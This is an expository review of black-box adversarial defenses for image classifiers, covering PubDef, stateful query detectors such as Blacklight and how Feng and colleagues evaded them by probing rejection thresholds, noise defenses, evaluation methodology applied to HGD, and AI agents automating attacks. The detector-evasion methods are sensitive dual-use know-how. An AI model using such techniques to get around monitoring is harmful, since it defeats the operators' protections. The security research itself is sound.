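The easiest way to attack a private classifier is probably to download a public one, compute adversarial images on it and hope that they also fool the private one. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to defend against this attacker, who can use every public model for the same task and any known attack algorithm, and picks the combination that works best. The attacker doesn't have the defender's parameters or training images, and can't train a network or run a query attack. Tramèr and colleagues' non-interactive attacker is stronger because they can train a copy of the defended model.

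PubDef trains the classifier on clean images and on images that transfer from public models:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x'_i), y)\right]$$

Each i stands for one attack algorithm run on one public model, x′ᵢ is the resulting image, and πᵢ is that image's weight in training. In the simplest version, the defender picks one i at random for each training step. The images don't depend on θ, so the defender can compute them once, before training. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that this makes training for 50 epochs about twice as fast as ordinary adversarial training.

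They arrived at this design by treating attack and defense as a game. They first trained four networks, each to resist PGD images from a different public model. If a defender picks one of the four at random, using the best possible probabilities, the expected accuracy is 73.0% against an attacker who also chooses optimally. A single network trained on all four kinds of image was at least 90.4% accurate on each kind.

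The choice of public models matters a lot. For CIFAR-10, the final defense uses one ordinary network, two adversarially trained ones (one for per-pixel changes and one for ℓ2 changes) and one trained to tolerate image corruptions. For ImageNet, it leaves out the ℓ2 network. All training images come from PGD. The test paired 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, including momentum, input diversity and the blurred attack, for a total of 264 attacks. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging one.

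| Defense | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best public adversarially trained network | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef's test is much better than HGD's because its attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to 0.0%, whereas HGD's "black-box" images at ε = 4 left the undefended classifier with 61.2%. PubDef also did well against attacks it wasn't trained on. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% under the attacks used in training and 63.0% under the worst of all 264.

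The generalization suggests that transferred images occupy only a small part of the perturbation budget, so a defense could cover that part and leave the rest exposed. If so, black-box security without white-box security is a sensible goal. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the changes that different attacks made to the same photograph. For attacks computed on adversarially trained networks, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. Each group had only 44 attacks (eleven algorithms on each of four models) and therefore at most 44 directions to find, so 15 should be compared with 44 rather than with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Changes computed on ordinary networks had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

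PubDef's accuracy under attack also depends on which kinds of public model it was trained against. Without the corruption-tolerant network in training, its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.6% to 56.9%, and without the ℓ2 network it fell to 60.1%. Both figures are below the adversarially trained network's 68.8%. New public models keep appearing, and if one is of a new kind, the defender may have to retrain.

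The claim depends on the attacker having neither PubDef's parameters nor a good surrogate. With the parameters, an attacker can run PGD on PubDef itself, which reduces its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could collect training images, pay people or use the target to label them, and train a private surrogate that might bypass the defense, but they don't report a test of this. Anyone can download the training images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so on these datasets an attacker could train a copy of PubDef from its published code. This attack is the obvious next one to try, although it is outside the stated threat model.

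PubDef needs separate protection against query-based attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it with the Square attack, a random search over square patches of the image. After 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network.

### Watching for similar queries

A query attack usually sends many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a detector that looks for this pattern in a record of each user account's queries. A neural network turns every query into a short list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking images, and the detector measures the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbors in the record. If that distance is too small, the service bans the account.

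An attacker can open more accounts, so *Blacklight* (2020) keeps one record of all users' queries and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning users. It rounds each image's pixel values, hashes many overlapping segments of the image, and keeps a small number of the hashes as a fingerprint. If enough of these hashes match an earlier fingerprint, it treats the query as part of an attack. *Blacklight* assumes that the attacker has only the query interface, with no leaked model, hacked server or insider.

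Chen and colleagues also proposed query blinding, a way around their own detector. The attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise transforms each query so that it no longer resembles the others, then tries to infer from the answer what the original query would have returned. This is difficult because a transformation large enough to fool the detector also tends to spoil the information the attack needs. Most blinded attacks failed against Blacklight.

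Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, found a better method, which uses the detector's rejections to measure its threshold. A rejection means that two queries were too similar. To estimate a gradient, for example, the attack sends copies of the current image with random noise added and compares the answers. Feng and colleagues first send a few noisy copies and count the rejections, then increase the noise if there are too many and reduce it otherwise. This binary search finds roughly the smallest amount of noise that gets past the detector. They then run the attack with that amount of noise and replace any rejected query with a new random one. They set the size of each attack step and the spacing of the search for the decision boundary in the same way.

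They left the detector running throughout and used no information about which detector it was or whether there was one. The table gives their success rates against Blacklight on 100 ImageNet photographs. NES and Square could change each pixel by up to about 13, and the other attacks were limited to a normalized ℓ2 distance of 0.05.

| Attack | Answers it needs | Unmodified | With query blinding | Adapted to the detector | Average queries per success |
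|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | scores | 0% | 25% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | labels | 0% | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | labels | 0% | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
| Boundary | labels | 0% | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

These tests used the kind of attacker that Blacklight was built to stop, so they refute its black-box claim. Some of the attacks still fail at least half the time, but an attacker needs only one that works. Blacklight does make attacks require more queries. On CIFAR-10, for example, NES needed about 1,500 instead of 900. At typical prices for commercial image classifiers, the extra cost ranged from under a dollar to about $18 per image.

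The account-banning detector was even easier to defeat. Feng and colleagues ran unmodified attacks and opened a new account after each ban. The Square attack succeeded on 98% of images with an average of two accounts, and the HopSkipJump attack succeeded on every image with an average of 21.

Neither stricter settings nor a second detector stopped the attacks. Raising Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of ordinary images it wrongly flagged from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time on CIFAR-10. When Blacklight ran together with another detector, PIHA, the Square attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

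These detectors need the classifier to stay private, though their own algorithm can be public. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters, or a good enough surrogate, can compute the whole attack offline and send a single image, which leaves the detector nothing to compare. PubDef was meant to stop attacks computed on surrogates, while other protections stopped query attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues list both detectors among those protections, although Feng and colleagues had posted their attacks on the detectors seven months earlier. Putting PubDef behind Blacklight therefore wouldn't be enough to justify assuming that attackers can't use queries.

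### Adding noise

A defender can also add random noise to each query before classifying it, which hides the small differences that a query attack measures. Sitawarin and colleagues combined PubDef with such a defense, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Square attack, without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.02 (about 5 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1).

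| Network | Noise | Clean | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | none | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | none | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef did slightly better than the adversarially trained network, though it lost about seven points of clean accuracy. It is easy to read too much into this, because noise also raised the undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%, almost the same as that of the adversarially trained network without noise. The undefended network has adversarial examples near practically every image, so the noise must mainly have made them harder to find with 1,000 queries.

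An attacker can average out the noise by repeating queries, and we can estimate how many repeats this takes. Suppose that a change lowers the margin by d, while the noise shifts each measured margin by a random amount with standard deviation s. If the attacker averages k answers for the image before the change and k for the image after it, the difference has a standard deviation of s√(2/k). For the difference to have the right sign about 98% of the time, this must be no more than half of d, which gives

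$$k \ge \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

The attacker needs eight answers per image when the noise is as large as the effect, and 200 when it is five times as large. The noise therefore multiplies the number of queries an attack needs, and whether that is enough to stop the attack depends on how many queries the service allows. The published test stops at 1,000, but Carlini and colleagues write in their guide that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are "not abnormal".

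The only secret in a noise defense is the current random draw, which changes with every query, so a leaked draw is no use against later queries. But if the classifier's parameters leak, the attacker can average gradients over simulated noise, as in the attacks on random resizing. Noise and detection might work better together, because a detector would flag an attacker who submits the same image hundreds of times. The attacker could then average over images that are just far enough apart to avoid rejection, which is roughly what Feng and colleagues' gradient estimate already does.

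Returning random labels for suspicious queries is riskier. Feng and colleagues point out that someone could send the same image twice and get a wrong label the second time, which would make the unchanged image an adversarial example.

### Testing a black-box claim

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide for white-box tests, so some of its advice needs adapting. A designer should first describe the attacker in enough detail for someone else to simulate it. The description should cover whether the attacker knows the method, has the training data and can train models, and whether the target returns scores or labels. It should also give a query limit, preferably one that the real service enforces rather than one that happens to suit the defense. The PubDef paper comes close to this standard.

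If the attacker knows the defense method and can train models, some surrogates must include the defense. The guide recommends a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) likewise advises attacking the whole defense, especially any preprocessing. Surrogates without the defense are still useful, partly because attacks on them converge reliably. The guide recommends these too, along with adversarially trained networks and ensembles of surrogates. The blurred attack that defeated HGD at ε = 16 used four undefended networks, so a test with only defended surrogates could have missed it.

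The guide also asks designers to publish their trained models, which would reveal the secret that a black-box claim depends on. One solution is to train several copies from different random starting points and different samples of the data, publish some as surrogates, and keep the rest private as targets. White-box attacks on the published copies then show how weak the defense is without secrecy. Testing the resulting adversarial images on the private copies shows how much protection secrecy adds.

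The attacks should differ substantially, so running both iterative FGSM and PGD adds little, and the test should include at least one attack that wasn't used in training. The guide recommends at least one attack that uses scores without gradients and one that uses only labels. It also suggests doubling the number of iterations to check that an attack has converged. That works for query attacks, but a transfer attack can become less effective with more steps, so the tester should try several step counts and choose among them on a spare copy of the defense. The tester should also run every attack on a comparable undefended model, because if an attack fails there too, its failure against the defense isn't evidence that the defense works.

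How to score a defense depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If the attacker gets several, an image counts as safe only if every attack on it fails, which is the all-or-nothing rule of the 2018 contest. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring and say that accuracy under the worst single attack is often nearly the same. That may not hold for transfer attacks, because each may fool the defense on different images. PubDef's designers report accuracy under the worst single attack, although their attacker may submit more than one image. That measure fits better when a single failed attempt gets the attacker caught, which is one of the situations they consider.

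The designer should also report the white-box result, because it shows how well the defense holds up if an attacker learns the secret. It also helps detect gradient masking, because the white-box attack should succeed wherever a black-box one does.

A defense could pass all of these tests and still be insecure. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Almost all of the designers had tried attacks adapted to their defense, which had not been routine in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, using only known techniques. A common mistake among the designers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

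### The procedure applied to HGD

A reasonable black-box claim for HGD would assume an attacker who has read the paper, can download Inception v3 and can train denoisers, but doesn't have the denoiser HGD is using. The claim should state separately how HGD performs against attackers with no queries and with, say, 1,000 or 20,000 queries per image. The perturbation budgets can stay at 4 and 16, as in the original tests.

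The table shows how much of this test exists. A dash marks an experiment that nobody ran in the papers discussed here.

| Attack on HGD | Accuracy at ε = 4 | Accuracy at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from undefended networks | 75.1% | 17.4% |
| Transfer through the attacker's own denoisers | – | – |
| Queries with scores | – | – |
| Queries with labels only | – | – |
| All-or-nothing score | at most 75.1% | at most 17.4% |
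| White-box | 0% | 0% |

The two transfer figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over two attacks from the designers' own paper, against a single denoiser, and the second comes from the blurred attack on the contest entry. The white-box figure at a budget of 16 follows from the result at 4, since a larger budget can't make the attacker weaker.

The experiment in the second row would be feasible, because training ten new denoisers would process only about a quarter as many images as ensemble adversarial training did. A tester could use eight of them as surrogates and two as targets, and craft attacks against all eight surrogates at once using PGD, momentum, input diversity and blurring. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The tester should also run the same attacks on an ensemble adversarially trained network, which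 Liao and colleagues used for comparison.

HGD would probably do badly even at ε = 4. A white-box attacker needs only ε = 2 to fool it on every image, so ε = 4 leaves room for an imperfect surrogate. Hiding MagNet's autoencoders increased the average change attackers needed by at most 50%. If hiding HGD's denoiser had the same effect, ε = 3 would be enough. This is only a rough guide, because MagNet's figures are average ℓ2 changes on much smaller images, but someone could test the prediction.

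Until someone does, papers that mention HGD should give the results of the strongest known attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues' guide, if a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the correct number to cite is 80%. For HGD, the numbers to cite are the 0% and 17.4% in the table, instead of the contest's 95.3%.

### Letting AI agents write the attacks

Defense-aware testing takes a lot of expert time. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer reimplementing the ICLR 2018 defenses than evaluating them, and estimate that only one paper re-evaluates existing defenses for every ten that propose new ones. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that defense-aware attacks "*cannot* be automated" because each defense needs its own adjustments.

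*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) tested how well AI agents could break defenses. It collected 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 papers, not including HGD or pixel deflection, and gave agents the code and 1,000 images to attack. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half its clean value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the first version of the paper, broke 11 of the 51. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

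The agents worked in four stages, and most failures came early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the defenses running in a usable form and found a way to compute gradients through 22. It carried out a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working iterative attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because they kept calling functions that the library didn't have. Several agents reduced the accuracy of MagNet, one of the easy cases, from 71.1% to less than 1%.

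In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and a group of agents together broke 37%. The group broke 87% of the simplified versions written as teaching exercises. *Claudini*, a 2026 paper, describes later agents that went beyond applying known attacks and devised new algorithms that outperformed existing ones against language models.

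An attempt costs a few dollars, so designers have little reason not to try an agent on their own defense before publishing. A successful attack would be very useful to them, but a failed one would be weak evidence of security, since the 2025 agents often failed because they couldn't get old code to run. The benchmark also gave the agents everything a white-box attacker would have. To test HGD's black-box claim, an agent would also have to train denoisers, and the computing time for that would probably cost far more than the agent.
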